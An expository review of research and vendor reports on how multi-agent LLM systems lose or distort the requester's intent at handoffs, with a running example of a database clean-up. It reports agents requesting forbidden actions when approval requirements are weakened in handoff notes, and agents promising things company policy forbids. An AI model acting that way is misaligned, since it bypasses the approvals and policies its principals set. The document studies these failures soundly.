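In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi published a test that is closer to a real request. They registered their plan in advance and recorded later changes publicly. The agents handled customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, while a language model played a customer who revealed information as the conversation went on. The customer could also act in the telecom tasks, for example by changing settings on their own device, but could only talk in the other two.

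The single agent talked to the customer and used the company's tools. The split system used three agents built from the same model: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent with sole access to the tools, and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations. They limited the split system's output to four times the 75th percentile for single-agent conversations.

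They judged 13 combinations of model and company to be mechanically sound. The split system did worse in 12 of them and tied in the other. In the main analysis of 12 combinations, it lost by an average of 28 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 44). These are the telecom results for the four models in that analysis:

| Model | Single agent | Split system | Split runs that used up the budget | Success in split runs that finished |
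|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% | 33% |

Running out of budget explains some of the losses, perhaps most of GPT-5 mini's. But Gemini 3 Flash solved only a third of the tasks even in the runs that finished, and those tasks may have been the easier ones. Yang and Shi also removed the budget limit for the three combinations where the single agent scored about 45% or less. The split system then matched the single agent at best, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

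GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored well below 45% alone on telecom, so Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that extra agents should have helped them. Instead, splitting the task lowered their scores by 13 and 22 points. This counts against applying the rule to conversations with users, though it is only two cases and one split design. The results don't show whether stronger models lose more from splitting. They also depended on which model played the customer. With a different one, the only tie became a 10-point gain for the split system.

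The split system also had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. Of 2,744 orders to change a record, the database agent carried out 25% exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist and 19% misnamed a tool's inputs, and the system corrected these. It refused or diverted 41% and reported back to the orchestrator.

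In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised the share of orders carried out as written to 72%, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this design and weaker evidence against splitting in general. The flaw still shows how splitting can separate information that a single agent would have in one context. A worker may not know the requester's purpose, and here the orchestrator didn't know what its worker could do.

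Yang and Shi's scoring comes closest to detecting a misread intent. On the airline and retail tasks, it compares the final database with the correct one, and on telecom it checks the customer's device. If the database clean-up had a test like this, written by someone who knew about the refunds, the 85 missing addresses would count as a failure.

But a wrong final state doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the customer or entered the wrong date. Yang and Shi sort failures by what happened, such as a wrongful change or no change at all, and a wrongful change can have either cause. They found that adding the policy adviser and the separate database agent did not measurably reduce wrongful changes.

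The main score can also miss harm that leaves the database correct. If an agent promises something the company forbids but doesn't carry it out, the airline and telecom scores can still count the conversation as a success. In two baseline runs with single agents, a second model flagged possible violations in 10% and 15% of the conversations scored as successful. Yang and Shi treat these figures as upper limits.

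The simulated customers also had fixed goals, so the test leaves out requesters who, like the retailer's manager, may still be undecided.

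## What recorded failures show about handoffs

A success rate doesn't show where a failed run went wrong, so somebody has to read the log of the messages the agents exchanged and the tools they called. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Only a small share of those failures were labeled as information lost between agents, though some of these losses probably don't appear in the logs.

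### How the researchers coded the logs

Cemri and colleagues began with more than 150 logs from five systems, averaging over 15,000 lines per log. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in different roles. The researchers used grounded theory, a method in which readers develop labels from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They continued until they found no new labels in further logs, which took each annotator more than 20 hours.

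Three annotators then labeled the same five logs independently. Cohen's kappa measures how well their labels match, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They first scored 0.24. After rewriting, merging and splitting the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five logs, an average of 0.88. They scored 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to draw up the list.

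So trained people can apply the labels consistently, but the labels may not identify causes. Three annotators can agree that an agent ignored its instructions without knowing why.

OpenAI's o1 model labeled the rest of the logs. When checked against human labels, it found 77% of the failures people had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were also in the human labels. The shares below are therefore approximate. They come from the April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which covers just over 200 logs. The conference version covers more than 1,600.

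| Category | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task specification (11.0%), not recognizing when to stop (9.8%), losing conversation history (3.3%), disobeying a role (0.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
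| Weak checking | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little or not at all (6.8%), checking incorrectly (6.7%) |

The category names describe their contents poorly. Nearly two thirds of "specification issues" are cases of agents repeating steps or not recognizing when to stop, rather than problems with how the request was written. The largest type under misalignment, in which an agent reasons one way and acts another, can happen to an agent working alone.

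None of the 14 failure types is a misreading of the requester's intent. The closest is disobeying the task specification, for which Cemri and colleagues suggest four possible causes: poorly designed roles, a poor prompt from the user, a model that doesn't understand its instructions, and a model that understands them but doesn't follow them. All four get the same label, even though the second and third can cause misinterpretation and the fourth is an execution error.

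Lin and colleagues distinguish misreading a goal from splitting it badly, but they drew these categories from published research instead of classifying logs, so they can't say how common each error is.

Four of Cemri and colleagues' failure types involve information the system had and then lost or ignored: lost history, restarted conversations, withheld information and ignored input. Together these make up only 7.5% of failures, which is probably too low an estimate of the damage done at handoffs. An agent that disobeys the specification or fails to ask a question may be working from an instruction that had already lost information, and the annotator has to decide which fault to record. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can look alike in a log.

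Some of what is lost in a handoff leaves no trace in the log. An annotator has to infer intent from what the requester typed, so the database clean-up would look like a success to anyone who didn't already know about the refunds.

### A failed login, step by step

One of the published examples comes from AppWorld, in which a supervisor agent directs others that each operate one app. The excerpt starts with the supervisor's instruction to the agent in charge of a phone app:

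1. The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password.
2. The phone agent opens the app's documentation.
3. The documentation says that the username is the account's phone number.
4. The phone agent tries to log in with the email address.
5. The app rejects the login.
6. The phone agent reports that the credentials are wrong and asks the supervisor for the correct username and password.

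The crucial fact was last present in the phone agent's context at step 3. The report at step 6 left it out, so the supervisor had no reason to look up a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what went wrong, the agents kept making failed attempts, and the task failed.

Cemri and colleagues classify this as withholding information. But the phone agent used the email address just after opening the documentation, so it may have overlooked the fact it supposedly withheld. The excerpt doesn't show whether it did. Neither agent misunderstood the goal, since both were trying to log in. This was an execution error that a poor report then made harder to fix. A single agent might have made the same first attempt, but it would still have had the documentation in its context when it tried again.

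### What the fixes achieved

A second example is closer to a misreading. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a small, fixed list of words. An unstated condition can explain that failure, but it can't explain what happened when they asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank. ChatDev still used a fixed list, and it introduced new errors.

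The researchers also tried to repair ChatDev while keeping the same model (GPT-4o) and user prompts. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. An extra check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. ChatDev already had agents that reviewed code, but reviewers in these systems often checked only whether the code compiled or had comments. One chess program passed every review even though it accepted illegal moves.

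The larger gain thus came from checking the finished work against the purpose of the whole job. ChatDev's original success rate appears in the paper as 33% in one place and 25% in another, but on either figure the repaired system still failed more than half of its tasks.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the system's design, not only from the model. The repairs support this, but they don't show that dividing the work caused the failures, because no single agent attempted the same tasks with the same extra check, and single agents also repeat steps and stop too early.

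The systems are also old. Most date from 2023 and 2024, and the reported failure rates come from runs with GPT-4o and Claude 3. Newer models may repeat themselves less or ask more questions, which would change the share of each kind of failure. Researchers still use the old logs, though. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 300 logs from the same collection to test a vocabulary for describing what agents do. They point out that agents often fail and recover several times in one run, so a mistake in a log may not have affected the final result.

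*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong between agents in more detail, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same faults occur in successful runs. Comparing failed runs with successful ones would help to identify which mistakes matter.

### Errors in a single message

*AgentAsk* (2025) studies only errors that arise when one agent passes a message to another, and tests whether a clarifying question at that point resolves them. Missing information, which it calls a data gap, accounts for 36.8% of these errors, and corrupted information for 30.9%. Another 20.7% involve "referential drift", where the two agents come to use the same term for different things. The remaining 11.6% are capability gaps.

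Asking one question resolved 82.5% of the data gaps and 75.4% of the corrupted messages, but only 58.3% of the drifting references and 49.5% of the capability gaps. A drifting reference may be harder to repair because the receiving agent sees nothing missing. For example, if the orchestrator writes "keep the original record" after a merge, one agent may think this means the older record, while another may think it means the record that the merge kept.

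These rates come from tests that include school mathematics and exam questions, which contain the information the agents need. When a request is incomplete, the orchestrator may not have that information to give them.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

Information can also reach the next agent in a weakened form. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed one requirement at a time from an agent that had correctly identified it to an agent that had to act.

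In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a redacted summary to be sent to a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. A reviewer agent marks this as a blocker and recommends asking for approval. The handoff note then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway, because the handoff note no longer treats approval as a requirement for sending.

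Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations, varying how a model wrote the handoff. They counted a requirement as weakened if the note dropped it, turned it into a caveat, or omitted a part that the next agent needed.

| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept the set fields | 27.8% | 0% |
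| Absorbed it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly framed the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left it for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The experiment's design makes the 97.2% less alarming. The researchers introduced each kind of distortion on purpose, so the table doesn't measure how often ordinary handoffs weaken a requirement. A model also simulated the several stages of compression in one response, so only one real handoff took place. The last agent had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop, which must have produced some of the forbidden actions.

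Sun and colleagues describe a complete requirement as having four parts: an order to stop, the condition that is still unmet, the person who can resolve it, and something safe to do in the meantime. In one set of damaged notes, agents requested the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only the unmet condition reduced this to 73.4%, while adding only the order to stop reduced it to zero. In another set, restoring all four parts reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero and increased how often agents recognized the requirement from 6.2% to 99.2%.

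For the database clean-up, this suggests that a remark such as "some customers may have open refunds" might do little good in the prompt for step 4. A better instruction, still one sentence long, would be "Do not delete a customer with an open refund until the finance team confirms payment; move the record to a separate list."

Telling the last agent to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, even though the damaged notes were not repaired. Because the final action was then usually acceptable, a test of the result alone would have missed the failed handoff. A worker that sees only part of a job may also fail to recognize that the whole job has a harmful purpose.

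### Notes written from notes

A long job may involve many handoffs, with each agent summarizing the previous agent's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much information is passed on in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each agent after the first received only a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent.

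The rules fit in 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of rounds with a note by the games' designer and in 0.6% without one. But all six models Liu tested learned less in the chain than as a single agent. By the end, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four rounds. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history didn't pass through the notes.

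Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. When agents still played from a 300-character note, but its writer could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Notes by gpt-6.1-sol, one of the models, contained 47% of a game's rules when it could read the complete record and 24% when it had only the previous note and a single round. Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries. Asking the writer to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured list made little difference.

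The loss occurs because some rules become clear only after several rounds. An agent that has seen one round can't state such a rule, and it leaves out of its note the observations a later agent would need to work it out. There was no loss in games that a model could learn within two rounds.

Liu also describes an earlier study by KC and Budathoki with just one handoff. They interrupted coding agents and had successors continue from the code alone, the full log, or different kinds of notes. The logs and notes reduced the successors' work but had a smaller effect on how many problems the successors solved. The task was already specified, so the successor didn't have to recover the goal from its predecessor's discoveries.

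A requester's words are easier to preserve than the rules of Liu's games, because an orchestrator can copy them into every prompt without working anything out. Liu's result applies more to what agents learn during the job. Suppose one agent notices during the merge that a few refunds appear only on older records, and another later finds that the customers involved all returned goods after their cards expired. Neither observation looks important alone, and if the first is missing from the handoff note, the agent at step 4 can't connect the two.

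## What builders of agent systems report

Several companies that build agents have published accounts of what went wrong when they split work and what they changed. The companies sell the systems they describe, choose which results to publish, and usually change several things at once.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers broad questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. A lead agent analyzes the question, writes a plan, and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. When they return their findings, the lead agent either orders more searches or writes the answer. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens.

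At first the lead agent could give subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others ran the same searches on 2025 supply chains. The instruction allowed both readings. The duplicated searches are a different problem, since a subagent can understand its subtask and still repeat work it doesn't know another agent is doing.

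Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A better objective would specify whether the subtask concerns 2021 or 2025, and boundaries would keep subagents from duplicating each other's work. Clear instructions matter more because the lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish and can't redirect one that has started on the wrong topic. Anthropic gives no error rates from before and after the change, so we don't know how much it helped.

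Another problem arose because users rarely say that they want good sources. Human testers noticed that early versions chose websites written to rank highly in search results over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts, which helped. This problem is easier to fix than the retailer's refund problem because nearly every user has the same preference, so a developer can write the condition once for everybody.

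### What the 90.2% gain measures

Anthropic reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but it doesn't give the underlying scores. In its example, the request was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The split system found the answer, and the single agent failed after a series of slow searches. This job is easy to divide by company and leaves little to interpret, so success on it is weak evidence that splitting helps a system understand a request.

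Extra computation may explain much of the gain. Anthropic analyzed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

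The 80% figure is a correlation, and it comes from a different test than the 90.2%. Splitting may also make the extra token use possible, if a single agent's context would fill up first. Giving a single agent the same number of tokens would test whether splitting itself helps. Tran and Kiela did this with questions that chain facts together and found little or no advantage for splitting, but Anthropic doesn't report a comparable test.

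Anthropic's later advice is more cautious. *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. The multi-agent designs typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. Anthropic charges for tokens, so this advice goes against its commercial interest, which makes it a little more credible.

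Anthropic also recommends dividing work by the context each part needs instead of by type of work. In one experiment, agents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. An agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons the feature works as it does. By the same reasoning, one agent should handle both the merge and the deletion in the database clean-up, since both depend on which records belong to the same customer. Another agent can reformat the phone numbers.

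### Cognition's case against splitting

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine their work, even though both subagents misunderstood their subtasks.

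Yan recommends sharing the full record of what the agents have done, and argues that copying the original request into each subtask isn't enough in a real product. Users usually explain what they want over a whole conversation, and the agent has often used tools before deciding how to divide the job. Any detail from the conversation or tool use can change what a subtask means, as a pasted list of open refunds would in the database clean-up.

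Even that doesn't solve the problem when subagents work at the same time. Two subagents may both know that the game is Flappy Bird, but one might draw blocky pixels and the other a smooth cartoon. Neither has misread the request, because the instructions left the style open and each agent had to pick one without seeing the other's choice. The parts might each be acceptable alone but make a bad game together. Yan therefore defaults to a single agent that works through the job in order. For very long jobs, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key decisions and events, though he warns that this is hard to get right.

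The Flappy Bird story is hypothetical, and Yan admits that it may seem contrived. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls his cases "toy examples" and points out that Anthropic's engineers were working on the same problem of getting the right context to each subagent. Yan and Anthropic were also describing different work. Anthropic's research subagents mostly read, so they can't leave two incompatible designs in the same program.

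Yan's other example comes from real products in 2024, when many large models were bad at writing code edits in the required format. Developers had the large model describe a change in words, so that a small model could rewrite the file. Very slight ambiguities in the description often led the small model to misread it and make the wrong edit. Now a single model more often decides on the edit and makes it in one action.

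This is the clearest case in these accounts of a handoff that caused misunderstandings until someone removed it. But Yan gives no error rates, and the large models had presumably become better at editing by then, since the work was originally split because they edited poorly. The model reading the instructions was also the weaker one, and a stronger model might have understood them.

### One writer and several advisers

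Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still objected to several agents writing code in parallel but described some arrangements that work. In most of them, one agent makes all the changes while others give advice. He attributed part of the shift to newer models, which are better at using tools and summarizing their context for others.

Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs per proposed change in code written by Devin, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan reports that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it may question something that the user wrongly asked for, such as an insecure design. Its context is also much shorter than that of an agent that has been coding for hours. Cognition hasn't published a comparison of reviewers with and without shared context,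 so the claim rests on its engineers' experience.

This complicates the advice to share everything. The agent that does the work needs the conversation to know what to build, but the same conversation can lead a reviewer to accept assumptions it should check. In the database clean-up, a reviewer told that "inactive" means 24 months without an order would probably count the remaining customers and approve, while one that saw only the deletion and the tables might ask why the company was deleting the records of customers it owed money.

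The reviewer might also object to things the manager wanted. In Cognition's system, the reviewer can work without knowing the user's intent only because Devin still has the user's instructions, compares the reviewer's findings with them, and decides which findings to act on. Yan says this step prevents endless loops, work outside the scope of the request, and changes that go against what the user asked for.

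Bugs are also a favorable case because a crash or a security hole is a fault under almost any request, while many misinterpretations are visible only to someone who knows the request's purpose. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried reviewers that saw a worker's full record, only its output, or only the code. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that no single view caught everything, but different views worked well in combination. The benefit of adding a reviewer with a fresh context may therefore come from having reviewers with different contexts.

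By contrast, an adviser consulted during the work needs the full context. Cognition let a smaller model consult a larger one, which it calls a "smart friend", whenever a problem looked difficult. It passed on a full copy of the smaller model's context because sending only selected parts risked poorly informed advice. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" also worked better than narrow ones. If the smaller model had never opened an important file, the most useful reply was to tell it to read the file and ask again, but larger models tended to offer a theory instead.

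The arrangement had limited success with Cognition's small model at the time, SWE-1.5, which wasn't good enough at recognizing when it needed help or what to ask. Two strong models from different companies did better together. SWE-1.5's weakness would also affect a subagent that had to decide whether to ask about a credit in a customer's record.

### How tightly to specify a subtask

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among several copies of Devin. Yan reports that the managers tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when they had little information about the code. The managers also acted as if the workers could see everything the managers saw. The workers didn't pass their discoveries on to other workers unless Cognition made a special effort to get them to.

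Suppose the retailer's orchestrator does have information about the refunds, and tells the worker to skip every customer with a positive amount in the "balance" column. If the company stopped updating that column last year, a worker that follows the instruction will still delete people who are owed money. A worker told only to keep anyone the company owes money to might find the current refunds table. The more detailed instruction is worse here because the orchestrator has less information about the database than the worker.

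This is compatible with Anthropic's advice to write detailed subtasks, despite the apparent contradiction, if the details specify the result and its limits and leave the method to the worker. Anthropic's four items mostly describe the result and its limits, except for the guidance on tools.

An engineer at Anthropic took this approach in a system that builds whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner agent expands the request into a product specification, with instructions to avoid detailed technical choices, because a mistake there would cause more errors downstream. The work then proceeds in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the coding agent proposes what it will build and how to test it, and an evaluator agent reviews the proposal until the two agree on these details. One agreement had 27 test criteria.

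The engineer gave the split system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a tool that makes simple video games. The single agent's tool looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The split system's games were playable, though it cost over 20 times as much. Each ran only once, and the split system also had an evaluator that clicked through the application looking for faults, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

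The planner had turned that one sentence into 16 features, including sound effects, music and an AI level designer. The engineer had told it to be ambitious and was happy with the result. But the evaluator checked the program against the planner's specification, not what the engineer had in mind. Someone who wanted a small, simple tool might have received a thoroughly tested program that didn't match their request.

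When a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the coding agent still worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because the coding agent built less without it. In this case, a better model reduced the need to divide the work but not the need to decide what to build. Older advice about splitting, including some from 2025, may be out of date for the same reason.

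### Unclear instructions at a large scale

Vague instructions become more expensive as the number of agents grows. Cursor ran a system of planners and workers for a week, with no human intervention, to build a web browser. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, lists several problems that he blames on Cursor's own instructions:

- An instruction to implement the official web specifications sent agents deep into obscure, rarely used features.
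- Nobody had said that the browser should be reasonably fast, and agents balanced speed against other goals only after Cursor added explicit instructions and time limits.
- Agents told to build the browser from scratch still used some existing libraries. A later run named the forbidden ones, which fixed the problem.

These are gaps in what a person wrote, so a better handoff between agents wouldn't have filled them. Lin found that constraints such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. Agents given long checklists concentrated on the listed items and neglected everything else. A splitter that turns a purpose into a checklist may cause the same neglect.

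Cursor later ran the closest thing in these accounts to a controlled comparison. It gave an old and a new version of its system the same job, the same models and the same time limit. The job was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one 11% to 77%. (Cursor had to pause one of the old runs before its second hour.)

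One fault that Cursor fixed resembles the mismatched art in Flappy Bird. Two planners, unaware of each other, would build the same concept in different ways. Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two delegated subtasks require the same decision. Agents also record decisions in shared documents. With one model, the old version of the system produced 54 software packages, three of them for SQL, the database query language, while the new version produced nine in all.

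So, contrary to Yan's general rule, parallel writers can produce a coherent program if somebody assigns each decision to one place. But Cursor changed many other things in the new version, and its results don't show the effect of each change. The job was also unusually well specified. Yan observes that the famous large-scale demonstrations of this kind all have a simple, checkable measure of success, which most real software lacks.

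Lin also concludes that cheaper workers can do the rest once a strong planner has removed the ambiguity. The cheapest mix of models cost $1,339 and used Cursor's own Composer 2.5 for the workers, while using GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565. Cursor benefits if customers accept Lin's conclusion. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* notes that SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. The result also may not hold for a request like the retailer's, because the SQLite manual had removed most of the ambiguity before any planner started.

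### What delegation costs the orchestrator

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), published on the software author Martin Fowler's website, is a user's account of these tools. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents working on one program. Three took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved perhaps half the time. But two subagents needed to understand the same part of the program, and each had to learn it separately.

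Checking on the subagents seemed to cause a larger problem. Twice, when the orchestrator checked on a subagent, its tool returned the subagent's entire record, which was tens of thousands of tokens long. The text then stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later decision. In Garg's view, this is worse than the one-time use of tokens, because the orchestrator is the only agent with the person's reasons for each choice in its context. He now avoids status checks that return full records, and he keeps tasks together when they need the same understanding of the program. The second rule matches Anthropic's advice to divide work by context.

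Garg notes that his evidence comes from one incident, and that the claim that status checks used more resources than duplicated work was the orchestrator's own estimate.

Garg had assumed that subagents would receive the coding and design guidance he loaded into the orchestrator, but in a later session he found that they didn't. He considered making the orchestrator list its planned subagents and wait for his approval each time, but concluded that he would soon approve the lists without reading them. Instead, he had the orchestrator tell each subagent which guidance to load, and kept the approval step for unusually large batches and for when it was unclear which agent owned a file.

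### Approving a plan before work starts

Several companies nevertheless recommend that a person approve a written plan before an agent changes anything. In "plan mode", Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files and answers questions but can't edit. It then writes a plan, which the user can correct before approving. Anthropic explains that an agent that starts coding immediately may solve the wrong problem. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the same procedure for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and suggests skipping it for obvious fixes and renames.

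*Planning*, a lesson from the UCSB Library rather than a vendor, also recommends using plan mode to resolve ambiguities and redirect an overeager agent, then working in small steps that are easy to check. None of these guides reports a test of whether approved plans lead to results closer to what people wanted.

Plan approval could help with the database clean-up in two ways. The manager would see "delete customers with no order in the past 24 months" while she could still change it, and the agent would have looked through the tables before writing the plan. It might have noticed that 85 of the 6,000 inactive customers had credit outstanding. Including that number in the plan would probably remind her of the refunds she forgot to mention. If the plan gave only the rule, she would have to remember them on her own.

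An Anthropic course for engineers suggests tracking how many rounds of rework each change needs and how often the finished code matches the approved plan. The first measure would catch some misinterpretations. The second measures only whether the agent followed the plan, so deleting the 85 customers would count as a success.

People also get tired of approving things. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), by an independent developer, reports that early versions of plan mode asked for permission so often that he never really used it. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, an interview, Yan describes having Devin state its confidence in its plan so that users know when to look closely. That helps only if the agent's confidence falls when it has misunderstood the request, and an agent that has found a clear rule for "inactive" may be very confident even if the user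 meant something else.

### A vague subtask rewritten

Suppose the manager has approved a plan, and the orchestrator now has to write the prompt for step 4. The short version is "Delete inactive customers." A longer version, combining the advice above, might look like this:

| Part | Prompt for the subagent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The company moves to a new sales system in two weeks. The manager wants every customer the company still deals with to appear there once, with working contact details. |
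| Boundaries | Work only in the customer table and its archive. Another agent is checking email addresses, so leave those alone. Do not contact any customer. |
| Fixed decisions | "Inactive" means no order in the past 24 months. The manager approved this definition. Move inactive records to the archive instead of erasing them. |
| Open decisions | Choose your own way to find the records and decide how many to move at a time. |
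| When to ask | If anything suggests that the company still has business with a customer, such as a credit, a return or a dispute, do not move that record. Continue with the others and report the question for the manager. |
| Report | Say how many records you moved, how many you held back and why, and what you assumed. |

An orchestrator could write this without knowing about the 85 refunds, because credits and returns are common reasons to keep a customer's details. If the subagent follows the rule, it moves 5,915 records and asks about the other 85. If it overlooks the credits, the addresses are still in the archive. The rule for asking also includes an order to stop, the kind of instruction that made the most difference in Sun and colleagues' experiments with weakened requirements.

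If the manager hadn't approved the 24 months, the orchestrator should say that it chose the figure itself and tell the subagent to get confirmation before moving anything. Otherwise the subagent can't distinguish the orchestrator's guess from the manager's decision. Leaving other decisions open protects against the over-prescriptive manager that Yan describes, since the subagent can look at the database before choosing a method.

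Nobody has tested this prompt, and it could fail. If 900 inactive customers have a few cents of loyalty credit, the manager will get 900 questions and may approve them all at once, including the 85 that matter. The orchestrator may also summarize "85 records held back, possible refunds" as "inactive customers archived," in which case the question would never reach her.

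## Evidence from people who divide work among themselves

When an agent does a subtask badly, the instruction may have been poor, or the model may be unable to do that kind of work. Studies of people help separate these causes because the participants can probably do the work. Most adults can add up a receipt, and army officers have years of training. In one of these studies, the people who gave the orders also judged whether the results matched their intent, a check that tests of agents rarely include.

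### The same work in large and small pieces

In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues had 110 people do simple office work both whole and in very small pieces called microtasks. Each person worked on one of three kinds of task:

| Task | Done whole | Done in microtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up a receipt with ten items | Add one item at a time to a running total |
| Sorting | Put seven lines of numbers in order | Compare two lines at a time |
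| Transcription | Type out a 30-second recording | Type out five short parts of it |

Participants did both versions, with and without interruptions. An interruption was a simple sum that blocked the main task until they solved it.

People made fewer errors with microtasks in all three kinds of work. The paper's statistical model estimates that about 10% of receipt totals were wrong when people handled the whole receipt at once, and 5% when they worked item by item. On average, 77% of participants preferred the microtasks. Microtasks took longer, though not significantly so in transcription, perhaps because people were already pausing the recording as they typed. Without interruptions, a receipt took about 42 seconds longer as microtasks according to the paper's text, but the statistical model implies a difference of only 19 seconds.

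Interruptions seemed to slow people down more when they did the task whole than when it was split into subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. This result matters less for AI agents, since software can pause an agent and restore its exact context.

Each participant did every piece of the job, so no work passed between people. The experiment is closest to a single agent working through its own steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the microtasks helped by getting people to write down intermediate results they would otherwise have kept in their heads. The researchers had also worked out the steps in advance, and each task had a correct answer. It is hard to misread "add this price to the total", so the errors were almost certainly made in carrying out the steps rather than in understanding them.

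### Workflows for open-ended editing

Editing somebody's writing leaves more room for misunderstanding. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends text to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Bernstein and colleagues found that, as a rule of thumb, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor.

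Some workers did too little. One was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors and fixed a single spelling mistake. Others did too much, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and replaced "dominant" with a list of ten synonyms. Both presumably understood the words of the request, but they either misjudged how much editing the writer wanted or didn't care.

Soylent deals with this through a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. One group of workers marks passages that need improvement, a second suggests changes, and a third rejects bad suggestions. No single worker can change very much, and other people check each change. Soylent's text-shortening feature typically cuts a passage to about 85% of its length without changing its meaning.

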